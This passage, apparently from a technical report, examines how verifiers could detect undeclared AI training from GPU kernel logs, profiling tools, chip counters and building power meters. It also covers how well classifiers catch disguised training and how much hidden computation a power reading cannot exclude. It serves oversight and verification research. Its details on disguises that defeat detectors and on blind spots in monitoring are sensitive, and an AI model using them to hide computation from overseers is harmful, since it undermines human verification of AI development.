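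Developers can have this problem even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *How to profile multiple tensorrt model inference simultaneously using CUPTI*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, zhi_xz described running several models at once and capturing every GPU kernel event, but being unable to tell which model each event belonged to. The reply suggested using correlation numbers to match events to their launch calls and then separating the calls by thread, or adding labels around each model. Both methods require knowledge of the program, since a thread number identifies a model only to someone who knows which thread runs which model.

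Even the lower link, between launch calls and GPU kernels, has failed at times. NVIDIA's release notes for an update to version 13.1 of CUDA, its GPU programming platform, list a fix for wrong correlation numbers between certain launch calls and their kernels. This ordinary software bug affected every profiling session after the first, and the resulting logs may have looked normal.

Without names and labels, an observer still has grid sizes, start times, durations and the order of launches. Training and inference are both repetitive, so a series of launches that recurs thousands of times is probably a step, and a shorter series that recurs 32 times within each step suggests a model with 32 layers. It is harder to tell what each launch computes.

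### Multiplications that cost the same

Suppose the observer has no names but does have good counters, and knows how many arithmetic operations each GPU kernel performed and how many bytes it moved. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns gives a result with MN entries. Each entry takes K multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole job costs

operations = 2MNK

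With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, the chip has to read both inputs and write the result at least once:

bytes ≥ 2(MK + KN + MN)

Both formulas are symmetric. M, N and K can trade places in any way and neither total changes.

That matters because training keeps multiplying matrices with the same three dimensions in different roles. Much of a language model's arithmetic takes place in its feed-forward layers. In a simple version, an *up-projection* widens the numbers that represent each token, a function such as ReLU follows, and a *down-projection* narrows them again. Widths of 4,096 and 14,336 occur in several open models with seven or eight billion parameters. With a batch of 4,096 tokens, three of the multiplications look like this:

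| Multiplication | M | K | N | Operations | Minimum bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-projection, forward pass | 4,096 (tokens) | 4,096 (narrow width) | 14,336 (wide width) | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 268 million |
| Down-projection, forward pass | 4,096 (tokens) | 14,336 (wide width) | 4,096 (narrow width) | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 268 million |
| Weight gradient of the up-projection, backward pass | 4,096 (narrow width) | 4,096 (tokens) | 14,336 (wide width) | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 268 million |

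The first and third rows have the same numbers in the same columns because the batch has as many tokens as the narrow width. Even an observer who obtained M, K and N from the launch arguments could not use them to distinguish applying the up-projection from computing the gradient of its weights. With 8,192 tokens the columns would differ, but each of the two totals would still be the same in all three rows.

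Grid size can help a little by distinguishing the down-projection from the up-projection and the weight gradient. MLC's multiplication used 512 blocks to produce 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 32,768 entries per block. If the library assigned the same number of entries to each block here, the down-projection would also use 512 blocks, while the up-projection and the weight gradient would each use 1,792. The library may divide the work differently, however, since some GPU kernels start a fixed number of blocks and have each block compute several pieces of the result.

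The operation count fixes the product MNK and the byte count fixes the sum MK + KN + MN, which gives two equations for three unknowns. The size of the result, MN, would provide a third equation. In the first row it is 58.7 million, so K = MNK ÷ MN = 4,096, and the byte equation then gives M + N = 18,432, which splits into 4,096 and 14,336. The observer would then know all three dimensions, but not which of the last two is M. In practice the byte count is unreliable, because the formula gives a minimum and a real GPU kernel may read the same data several times. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses counters of this kind to identify models.

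What remains is order and context. In the forward pass an up-projection comes before its down-projection, with a brief, cheap operation in between. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and needs two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, the first for the gradient of the weights and the second to carry the error back to the layer before. All of them cost the same again. A simple feed-forward layer thus accounts for six equal multiplications in a training step, two on the way forward and four on the way back, and an observer who can find the turning point can assign most of them. (Some training programs repeat part of the forward pass during the backward pass to save memory, which spoils the count.)

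The totals do distinguish some kinds of work. If a decode step handles 64 tokens at once, the same up-projection needs one sixty-fourth of the arithmetic but still moves 120 million bytes, nearly all of them weights. No full-sized training multiplication in the table has that ratio of arithmetic to bytes moved.

### Fusion, compilers and recorded launches

So far each multiplication has had its own GPU kernel. Every separate GPU kernel has to read its inputs from memory and write its result back, so engineers try to combine several operations in one GPU kernel, which is called *fusion*. In MLC's example, a fused version would set the negative numbers to zero before writing the result. The chip would then avoid writing 34 million bytes and reading them again, and most of ReLU's 11 microseconds would disappear.

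If the multiplication and ReLU were fused, the log would have one line instead of two, and counters could not reliably show whether ReLU was there. ReLU takes roughly one operation per entry, against 8,192 for the multiplication, so using ReLU, a similar function or none at all changes the operation count by about a hundredth of a percent. Fusion goes further in *attention*, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, where a single GPU kernel often performs two matrix multiplications and the normalization between them. MLC advises anyone who publishes a speed for such a GPU kernel to state whether the operation count covers the full problem, the selected part of it or the work the chip actually did. An outside observer has to choose one of these counts without knowing which applies.

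Conversely, MLC points out that one Python call may launch several GPU kernels, copy memory, or just wait for earlier work. For instance, a library may split a long multiplication into parts and start a second GPU kernel to add up the results.

Compilers make these boundaries less stable. PyTorch's compiler analyzes a whole model, chooses which operations to combine, and generates new GPU kernels for the combinations. By default it names each kernel after the operations it contains, which helps an observer, but a programmer can switch this off. The next version of the compiler may also group the operations differently. Two logs from the same model can therefore differ in their lines, grid sizes and totals per line, so a catalog that fits one log may not fit the other.

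When software uses *launch graphs*, the individual lines can disappear from the trace. The software records a series of launches once and then replays it with a single call, which saves time when the GPU kernels are short, as they are in decode. NVIDIA's timeline tool, Nsight Systems, traces such a graph as a whole by default, without the GPU kernels inside it, according to its *User Guide*. The trace then contains little more than a start time, an end time and the graph's number, so a step with a thousand launches could become one line. The observer would still know that the same graph ran repeatedly, and how long each run took, but could no longer count layers or compare multiplications.

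Nsight Systems can also trace every GPU kernel inside a graph, but according to the guide this "may cause significant runtime overhead". Keren reported this overhead in another forum thread, *Cuda graph profiling questions*. NVIDIA's reply confirmed that the current software method adds overhead and said that a hardware event system could reduce it significantly, though only on certain platforms and on Blackwell chips such as the B200. An inspector with older hardware still has to choose between slowing the workload to trace every kernel and recording less detail.

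What a trace captures also depends on when tracing begins. Labels inside a graph normally appear on the timeline only if the software recorded the graph while the profiler was active, and the alternative is experimental. Even in its system-wide mode, Nsight Systems covers only GPU programs that the same user started after the collection began. A verifier who switched it on in a running data center would miss the jobs already under way.

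### Recovering a model from its compiled program

An observer who has the program itself can do far better. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a decompiler that turns a compiled neural network back into a readable model. It is designed for models that companies compile for small devices at the edge of a network, where an attacker can copy and run the program.

In such a program, each operation or fused group has become a function in machine code. NeuroDeX first extracts the functions with Ghidra, an ordinary decompiler. Many of these functions begin by checking the dimensions of their inputs, so the expected dimensions appear in the code. One function in the paper has an input of 1 × 28 × 28 × 28 × 4 and an output of 1 × 112 × 28 × 28. Both have the same number of entries, since 28 × 4 is 112, which suggests that the function only rearranges data. Where the dimensions fit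 several operations, a language model reads the decompiled code and identifies the right one. NeuroDeX then runs the program and monitors its memory to recover the weights and the order of the functions. Any input of the right format is enough, even a trivial one, because every input passes through the whole network.

Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 compiled programs made from 12 common models. It identified the type of operation correctly in 99.22 percent of cases for programs from the TVM compiler and 97.62 percent for those from GLOW. After a repair stage for the remaining errors, it recovered nearly identical models from all 88 programs with ordinary weights. The other eight programs were *quantized*, meaning the compiler had rounded their weights to a coarser format to save memory. The models recovered from these were only similar in function, with an average accuracy of 72 percent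 when only the first answer counted and 86 percent when any of the first five could be correct.

Two side results are relevant to launch logs. Li and colleagues tried to classify functions by their mix of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, and found that the types overlapped heavily. Counting arithmetic operations was therefore not enough to tell functions apart even with access to the code, which agrees with the matrix example. They also retested BTD, an earlier decompiler that trains a separate recognizer for each compiler version. The recognizers were less accurate on programs from other versions. In addition, 57.9 percent of BTD's training data for TVM also appeared in its test data, so its earlier results were probably too favorable.

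NeuroDeX avoids that dependence on versions, but its results assume a standard compiler, a complete copy of the program, and the ability to run it and read its memory. A launch log provides neither the code nor the memory. The operations NeuroDeX classifies, such as convolution and pooling, are typical of image recognition, so its results may not carry over to a large language model spread over many GPUs. The 99 percent figure is therefore best read as evidence that compilation preserves most of a network's structure, not as an estimate of what an outside observer could recover.

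### What each method costs to run

A verifier would like to record everything all the time, but an operator will object to anything that slows the chips. Reading the built-in counters avoids this conflict, since Rahman and Tajdari found no measurable slowdown from reading their nine counters once a second. Since the H100's generation, NVIDIA chips have offered a richer set, including the share of time that the matrix units are busy and the traffic on the links between GPUs. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, used this set for four weeks on 52 working servers with four H100s each and noticed no interference with other profiling tools. Some readings had to be corrected for changes in the chip's clock speed. For one measure, the correction reduced the average difference from a detailed profiler's values from 28 percentage points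 to about two.

Timeline tracing, which produces launch logs, adds more overhead. In *StriaTrace*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a typical overhead of 10 to 20 percent for the two standard tools, Nsight Systems and PyTorch's profiler. But in their own tests on a service with eight simultaneous requests, Nsight Systems raised the median time per token by 34 percent and PyTorch's profiler by 84 percent. Most of the overhead comes from recording all the software calls that lead up to each launch. StriaTrace, which they built for Alibaba's language-model services, skips those calls and records only the start and end times of GPU kernels and memory copies, along with a few dozen labeled stages on the CPU. Its overhead was 5.2 percent with eight simultaneous requests and 0.6 percent with 256.

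*Per-kernel profiling* reads detailed counters for each GPU kernel separately. The tool for this, Nsight Compute, can run the same kernel several times to collect all the counters, and in MLC's example it also clears the chip's caches before each repetition. Rahman and Tajdari put the resulting overhead in Wave at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. At that rate, the 40-minute fine-tuning run from the opening case would take about nine to 36 hours.

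| Method | Finest detail | Slowdown | All-day use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in counters | Averages over 0.1 to 1 second | None measured | Yes | Rahman and Tajdari; Wassermann and colleagues |
| Start and end times only | Each GPU kernel | About 1 percent under load, 5 percent when lightly used | Yes, in production for six months | Wu and colleagues |
| Full timeline tracing | Each GPU kernel and the calls behind it | 10 to 20 percent, sometimes much more | No, short sessions | Wu and colleagues |
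| Per-kernel profiling | Operations and bytes of each GPU kernel | 1,200 to 5,300 percent | No, selected GPU kernels | Rahman and Tajdari |

Storage is a further limit. One model in the StriaTrace tests produced about 1,600 records per GPU in a 12-millisecond step, or 3.54 GiB a minute for a server with eight GPUs. Wu and colleagues therefore discard the detailed records of normal steps and send on only about 1.6 percent of the data, from unusually slow steps. This suits engineers looking for faults, but a verifier would also want the normal steps, because a hidden training run need not be slow. Training records may be easier to store. At the same size of roughly 60 bytes per record, the three million launches of the fine-tuning run would take up less than 200 MB per GPU.

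StriaTrace comes closest to a launch log that can run all day, but it saves time by omitting the launch-call records that a correlation number would link to framework operations. The built-in counters lose more information, because each reading is an average over at least a tenth of a second, which is long enough for about a thousand multiplications like MLC's.

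## From power and utilisation readings to the kind of work

Identifying the kind of work a chip did, the second of the six levels, takes far less detail than listing its operations. An observer can conclude that a chip spent forty minutes training a model without knowing which matrices it multiplied. The evidence is in patterns that last seconds or minutes, and these can appear even in readings too coarse to separate two GPU kernels.

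### How training looks different

Since the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much as running the model on them. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training therefore needs about three times the energy, and that nobody can avoid using the extra energy without giving up the weight updates. But a power meter doesn't count tokens, so it cannot show that ratio directly. A busy GPU may also be close to its power limit already, in which case extra work takes more time rather than more power.

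In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded each GPU's power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs of a model answering requests. In the fine-tuning traces, the forward pass appears as a short stretch of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven one. When the program saves a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, most computation stops and the power drops to a low plateau, a drop that does not occur in continuous serving.

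The optimizer update changes the power draw for a much shorter time. A common optimizer keeps two running averages for every parameter and moves roughly 28 bytes per parameter in each update. For the 3-billion-parameter model in the opening case, that is 84 GB, which takes an H100 about 25 milliseconds at its full memory speed of 3.35 TB a second. The arithmetic units have little to do in that time, so the power dips. A whole step in that run takes about 0.77 seconds (forty minutes divided by 3,100 steps). A fast current probe can resolve the dip, but a counter read once a second is too slow.

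The largest swings in power come from many chips working in step, because their individual rises and falls add up. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load within a fraction of a second at the end of a training step, and this may happen every few seconds. An ordinary cloud data center runs many millions of small jobs with staggered starts, and its total power changes over minutes or hours.

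A single chip shows little of this rhythm. On one A100, an older data-center GPU, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training steps changed the power by about 0.4 percent. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares fine-tuning on single servers with a rack of servers training together. Cycles of one to five seconds accounted for less than 4 percent of the power variation on the single servers and 30 percent on the rack, although the rack's figure comes from one 152-second trace.

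Power draw rises and falls about once a second in many large runs, but the rate varies. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, cite reports from grid monitoring that link AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a wider range, from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Parshall analyzed logs from 16 H100s fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model, in which each step took just over ten seconds. The GPUs together drew about 11 kW for nearly six seconds and then 8.6 kW for about four and a half. One reason the steps took so long was that part of the model was kept in CPU memory, so the software had to keep moving data to and from the GPUs.

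Inference and other computing have no single signature. Decode usually has no fixed rhythm, but Wang and colleagues found a repeating cycle when they kept the number of requests constant. The requests started together, finished at similar times and were replaced by the next group, so prefill and decode alternated with a period close to the average response time. Non-AI programs vary even more. *Minos* (2026) describes a scientific program that left the GPU nearly idle most of the time, with rare bursts, because only one part of its calculation ran on the GPU. Inference with a Llama model on the same type of chip produced power spikes throughout.

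### Classifying one chip at a time

A *classifier* is a program fitted to labeled examples so that it can label new recordings. Rahman and Tajdari built one for the nine built-in counters, using 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idling. The researchers had disguised 421 of the training runs.

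They cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and reduced each window to 166 numbers, such as the average power, its variation, and how closely a reading resembled the one ten seconds earlier. A *random forest*, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then labeled each window as training or not. On runs left out of the fitting, 98.2 percent of the labels were correct. The classifier identified 98.90 percent of the training windows and wrongly labeled 3.06 percent of the others as training. Five-second windows gave nearly the same accuracy.

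Tracking a cycle takes at least two readings per cycle, so one reading a second is too few for a cycle that lasts about a second. The classifier must therefore rely on slower or more indirect signs, such as how steady the power is and how memory use grows at the start. The researchers also tested a simpler rule based on the number of arithmetic operations per byte moved. They calculated this number for 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 35.3 percent fell within the range for training. Decode configurations stayed outside that range, but some prefill configurations matched training almost exactly.

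Accuracy depends on which chips the classifier is trained on. A classifier trained on one data-center model was consistently more than 90 percent accurate on the others, but one trained on a consumer chip often scored below 50 percent on data-center chips, which is worse than chance. Training on eight of the nine chip models raised accuracy to above 99 percent on the ninth. This tested the classifier on unfamiliar hardware but not on unfamiliar programs, because much the same programs ran on the other eight. When Rahman and Tajdari instead left out one undisguised program at a time, accuracy averaged 97.6 percent.

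The more serious gap for a verifier is in the inference examples. Rahman and Tajdari say that the kinds of work they did not test include multi-user serving, which is what a chat service does. They also used no more than eight GPUs at a time, all in one server. The false-alarm rate in a working data center could be higher or lower than 3.06 percent.

Gargiulo and Kulp used their current probe for a more controlled comparison. On a single H200, they ran 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their 930 recordings of undisguised work included 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. Each recording lasted five seconds, with 10 million readings a second. Like Rahman and Tajdari, they used random forests, first to separate AI from other work and then to separate training from inference.

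The classifier was 97 percent accurate across the three classes on language models whose recordings were left out of the fitting. Answering "training" every time would have scored 55 percent. None of the 30 numbers calculated from each recording depended on the overall size of the signal, so the classifier could not sort the work by how much power it drew. The optimizer update was the most recognizable part of training.

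For each language model, the training and inference recordings used the same batch size and differed only in the task. This isolates the effect of the backward pass and the update, but it also makes the inference unusual, because it consisted only of forward passes over whole batches, like prefill, with no decode. The 97 percent result therefore doesn't measure how well the probe would separate training from a chat service, which spends much of its time in decode. The researchers also made sure every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. If a step took ten seconds, like the one in Parshall's data, some five-second recordings would miss the update.

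### Finding a rhythm in a building's power

A meter on a building's input cable needs no access to the chips, but its reading combines the power use of everything in the building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues look in this combined reading for the shared rhythm of a large training run. The rhythm's frequency drifts, so a test for one fixed frequency can miss it. They therefore adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a changing frequency.

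1. Cut a five-minute power trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, in bins 0.0625 cycles wide.
3. Divide each strength by the middle value for its frame and take the logarithm. The result, L, is high where one frequency stands out.
4. Find the path through the frames, with one bin per frame, that has the highest average score after a deduction for changes of frequency.

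The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ · Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the path's bin in frame j, and λ, which they set to 1, is the cost of moving by one bin. A real rhythm stays strong while it drifts from bin to neighboring bin, so the deductions are small. Random noise also has strong bins, but they are scattered, and jumping between them costs more than it gains. The method reports training when V exceeds a threshold that only one in a hundred traces without a dominant training run would exceed. In one example, an inference trace scored 0.73 against a threshold of about 0.91.

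The team tested the method on simulated power traces, 200 of each kind. It detected every training run when the rhythm wandered moderately and 96 percent when it wandered most. A fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent of runs when the rhythm was perfectly steady but only 23 percent when it wandered moderately. The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Power meters can easily do this, but ordinary smart meters take readings far less often.

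These are good results for a simulation. The training part uses Ko and Zhu's model, whose values come from published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measured traces. Their inference model has no fixed rhythm, but Wang and colleagues measured one under a constant load. The period of that rhythm would probably be too long for the search range when answers are long, but might fall within it when they are short.

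The simulated data centers with and without a dominant training run both included four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, which shared a tenth of the peak power. The method had to detect whether one large run accounted for the other nine-tenths. The two-GPU fine-tuning job in the opening case runs at about 1.3 steps a second, well inside the search range, but in a large building it would be part of the background. Parshall's ten-second steps produce a strong rhythm on the 16 GPUs, but its basic frequency of 0.1 cycles a second is below the search range.

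| Study | Instrument | Test material | Result without disguise | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in counters, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2 percent accuracy | No multi-user serving |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, 10 million readings a second | 930 recordings on one H200 | 97 percent accuracy on unseen models | No decode |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Building meter, 20 readings a second | Simulated power, 200 traces of each kind | At least 96 percent of training found, 1 percent false alarms | No measured facility data |

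The three percentages are not directly comparable. The first two give the share of labels that were correct for single chips, in collections where more than half the runs or recordings were training. The third gives the share of large training runs detected at a chosen false-alarm rate.

### Results on disguised training

All three groups also tested training they had disguised as something else. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise. Their classifier detected all the training in a family when it had examples of that family. Without them, detection averaged 92.2 percent, but it was below 90 percent for five families and only 43 percent for the hardest. In the tests with several GPUs, detection was at least 99.6 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp, also without examples of the disguise under test, detected at least 99 percent of the training for three of their four disguises and 48 to 88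 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule based on the optimizer's power dip raised detection for the fourth to at least 98 percent.

In the building simulations, the most effective disguise hid up to 73 percent of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. Disguises on the H200 reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, and the most effective ones in the simulations required 93 to 267 percent more computation in small-scale trials.

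The relevant results for a verifier are those for unfamiliar disguises, because a verifier can't count on having an example of the disguise an operator invents. Even these results may overstate how well detection works, since the same researchers designed both the disguises and the detectors.

### When training is rare

The share of flags that are right depends on how common training is as well as on accuracy, so an accuracy of 98 percent doesn't mean that 98 percent of the flags are right. For example, a verifier might apply Rahman and Tajdari's rates to a data center with 10,000 GPUs, of which 100 are training.

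- Of the 100 training GPUs, 98.9 percent get a flag, which makes about 99 correct flags.
- Of the other 9,900, 3.06 percent get a flag, which makes about 303 false ones.

The verifier has about 402 flags, and only a quarter of them are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

where r is the share of training that the classifier finds, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of GPUs that are training. In Rahman and Tajdari's own tests, 97.4 percent of the flags were right, because training made up more than half of the material. The classifier is the same in both cases. Only p has changed.

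At p = 1 percent, f would have to fall to about 1 percent for half the flags to be right. If f fell to 0.1 percent, nine in ten would be right, provided the classifier still found as much training. In practice it would find less, because lowering f means requiring stronger evidence before raising a flag. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the threshold can be set to suit the user. A regulator looking for secret training might accept many false alarms, while a cloud company would want to avoid wrongly accusing its customers.

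Longer observation does not always help. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at the same rate an average GPU running no training would receive 88 false flags a day. If these errors were scattered at random, a verifier could ignore isolated flags and act only on GPUs with many. But if a legitimate program resembles training, its GPUs will get flags in window after window, and more data will make the verifier more confident in the wrong conclusion.

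Kimpson and colleagues combined the scores of successive windows into a single decision and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. They warn that false alarms at a real facility could be more correlated than in their model, so a verifier would have to set the alarm threshold from that facility's records.

### What a training flag establishes

The building meter provides evidence of a repeating schedule. Calling that schedule training requires the further assumption that nothing else at the site repeats in the same way. Kimpson and colleagues tested this assumption with five simulated loads that did not train a model:

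- a loop of non-AI GPU kernels with a similar cycle,
- an oscillating power controller,
- inference with requests arriving at regular intervals,
- a program that computed gradients but made no updates,
- a run that carried out every training step and then discarded its updates.

They gave the verifier three decision rules that combined several properties of the trace, rather than only the single score V. Every rule labeled each of the five loads as training in at least 97 percent of traces. A better detector would not solve the problem, because a detector has only the trace to work from and will flag two loads equally often if they produce the same traces. A faster or closer instrument helps only where the loads differ in something it can measure.

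Some of these loads have counterparts in ordinary operation. The A100 that the team measured had a power-management cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever its load varied. This should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers of separate chips aren't synchronized. Their combined power swing grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips, while the swing from synchronized training grows in proportion to the number of chips. Across 10,000 chips, the swing from the controllers would be about 100 times that of a single chip, and the swing from synchronized training would be 10,000 times.

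Permitted AI work is a harder case. Kimpson and colleagues note that servers dedicated to prefill or to large batches, such as bulk evaluations, may repeat synchronized forward passes and produce a cycle like that of training. A company that only tested its finished models could therefore trigger the alarm.

Electric utilities have also had trouble interpreting their readings. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes two cases from the grid of Dominion, an American utility. An oscillation of about 0.40 cycles per second was first mistaken for a grid stability problem, but the review attributes it to changing data-center work. Another, at nearly 15 cycles per second, lasted about two hours in an area with many data centers. The facility's owner confirmed that it came from backup power units. Both recordings were accurate, but explaining them required knowledge of the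 equipment and the work behind the meter.

The label has somewhat more support on a single chip, because the current probe can detect the optimizer update itself. But detecting the update shows only that a program carried out that operation, not which model it updated or whether anyone kept the result.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and evaluation

"Training" covers several activities that a research record would list separately. *Pre-training* builds a general model from a large body of text, and *fine-tuning* then adapts it. *Reinforcement learning* has the model produce answers, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. None of the three studies tested whether its readings could distinguish these activities.

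| Finer label | Present in the three studies | Tested as a separate label |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Large runs only in simulation | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, in several forms | No, part of "training" |
| Reinforcement learning | Not among the listed workloads | No |
| Evaluation | Only as inference in general | No |

Pre-training and fine-tuning are hard to separate because both repeat the same three phases. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, fine-tuning repeats them more slowly, at 0.3 to 0.7 cycles a second against 0.5 to 1.5 for other training. But the two ranges overlap, and Parshall's example of fine-tuning lies outside both. The number of chips and the length of the run would probably be better clues. A run of months on thousands of GPUs suggests pre-training. A run of forty minutes on two GPUs suggests a smaller job, but it could still be pre-training if a researcher is testing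 an idea on a tiny model.

Different kinds of fine-tuning may be easier to tell apart. Gargiulo and Kulp made 170 recordings each of full fine-tuning, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) and *gradient accumulation*. LoRA trains only a small number of added parameters, which shortens the optimizer update. Gradient accumulation processes several batches before each update, which makes updates less frequent. There is therefore a physical reason to expect the recordings to differ. The researchers merged all three into one training class, but they published the recordings with their original labels, so anyone could now test whether the three can be distinguished.

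Reinforcement learning is the most awkward case because it includes both inference and training. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes a cycle in which the system generates answers, calculates the probability the model assigns to each token, trains on the answers and copies the new weights back to the part that generates. These stages may take turns on the same GPUs, so the right label for a chip changes during the run. They may also use separate groups of GPUs, which work either in turn or at the same time. In that case, a chip assigned only to generating answers does inference throughout its part of the run.

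Labelling each chip's work from its power draw could be misleading. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models. During reinforcement learning of the larger reasoning model, which has 32 billion parameters, the GPUs that generated answers drew about 600 watts each. Those that updated the weights averaged only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three-quarters of the time waiting. This reverses the usual expectation that training draws more power than inference.

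Generation used 87 percent of the energy in that model's final stages of training, and Morrison and colleagues call it "functionally identical" to large-scale inference. A verifier who labeled every chip correctly and added up the energy would therefore record most of the process as inference, although its purpose was to change the model's weights. To recognize it as training, the verifier would have to connect the two groups of chips, for example by detecting the regular transfer of new weights between them.

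A correct two-way classifier would group evaluation with the chat service, but the way requests arrive might separate them. The researcher in the opening case submits 1,000 problems and stops when the last one is done, while chat traffic rises and falls with its users. If the test program keeps a fixed number of problems in progress, it also meets the condition under which Wang and colleagues found a repeating cycle. These differences may distinguish a benchmark from a public service, but a company processing a large batch of documents overnight would produce much the same pattern as the benchmark.

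## How much computation a power reading can establish

Correctly identifying the kind of work a chip did does not establish how much of it ran. The amount, which is the third of the six levels, matters because several proposed rules set a threshold in operations, as the former executive order did at 10²⁶. A chip could serve a chat model, as its operator declared, and train something else in the remaining time. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson and colleagues, uses measurements on NVIDIA A100 GPUs to calculate how much of this undeclared computation a power meter could miss.

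### From work to power and back

Someone who knows the rate of operations F, the energy per operation r and the overhead P₀ can easily calculate the power P = rF + P₀. This is the *forward problem*. A verifier has a meter reading of P and wants to find F, which is the *inverse problem*.

Chips use energy mainly when their transistors switch, and Kimpson and colleagues derive the energy per operation from the standard formula for switching:

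r = α · (C/N) · V²

C is the capacitance of the circuits, α the share of it that switches in one clock cycle, N the number of operations the chip completes per cycle, and V the supply voltage. The clock speed cancels out, since doubling it doubles both the power and the operations per second. It still matters indirectly, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. The operator can influence all of these factors, and a meter outside the chip does not measure any of them separately.

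To measure how much each factor matters, the team multiplied matrices of one size on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. They could not control the clock, so their figure for voltage is an estimate.

| What varies | Highest energy per operation divided by lowest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit down to 8-bit | 13.5 | Measured |
| Values that the chip multiplies | 1.88 | Measured |
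| Location of the data, in the chip's cache or in external memory | 1.04 | Measured |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 | Estimated |

The combination that used the least energy took 0.786 picojoules (pJ) per operation, and the one that used the most took 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule, so a trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each draw one watt. Location made little difference here because a large matrix multiplication performs many operations on every byte it fetches. It would probably matter more in decode, which depends on memory traffic.

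Independent measurements also show that a chip's power draw depends on the values it processes. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied matrices of 16,384 rows and columns on an A100. The chip drew about 239 watts when all the entries in a matrix were the same and 398 watts when they were random, because circuits use more energy when the bits passing through them keep changing. The random case drew 67 percent more power but ran 4 percent slower, so the extra power did not come from extra computation. A later study by Gregersen and colleagues, summarized in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), found power changes of nearly 40 percent while the average running time stayed the same.

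Suppose a meter shows 200 watts above the overhead. The chip might be doing 100 trillion operations a second at 2 pJ each, or 200 trillion at 1 pJ. Both give the same trace, so a verifier can't calculate the amount of work from the trace alone, only the range of amounts that would fit it. A better meter doesn't narrow that range, and neither does a longer recording, which averages out noise but leaves the energy per operation unknown. The team assumed a perfect meter throughout.

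### The largest amount that a reading cannot exclude

Kimpson and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the meter and that the declared work really ran. They define β as the largest amount of undeclared computation that the reading cannot rule out, divided by the amount the machine could do in the same period at full speed in the declared number format. A β of 0.5 means that the operator might have hidden up to half of that full-speed amount.

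Energy sets one limit on β. The verifier has no grounds for an alarm as long as honest work could explain the total energy. Honest work might use as much as r_high per operation, on top of the highest plausible overhead. If the declared work actually used only r_low and the overhead was at its lowest, the difference is energy that could have gone to other work. Dividing it by r_min, the lowest cost of an undeclared operation, gives the number of operations it could pay for. As a share of capacity,

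β_energy = h · (r_high − r_low) / r_min + ΔP₀ / (r_min · F_max)

where h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, ΔP₀ is the uncertainty about the overhead in watts, and F_max is the machine's top speed in the declared format.

Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, so at most 1 − h is free. During that time the chip could use a different number format, in which it runs γ times as fast:

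β_capacity = (1 − h) · γ

The undeclared work has to satisfy both limits, so the smaller one applies. The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about what it should have cost. The capacity limit falls with h, because a busier chip has less room. The verifier's worst case is therefore where the two lines cross. Writing the energy limit as s·h + b, where s is its slope and b the overhead term, and setting it equal to (1 − h)·γ gives

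h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

β* = γ · (s + b) / (s + γ)

An operator can choose how much work to declare, so β* is the figure a verifier has to plan for.

### The result for one A100

For their main estimate, Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. This removes the largest source of uncertainty, and a declared operation then uses between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ.

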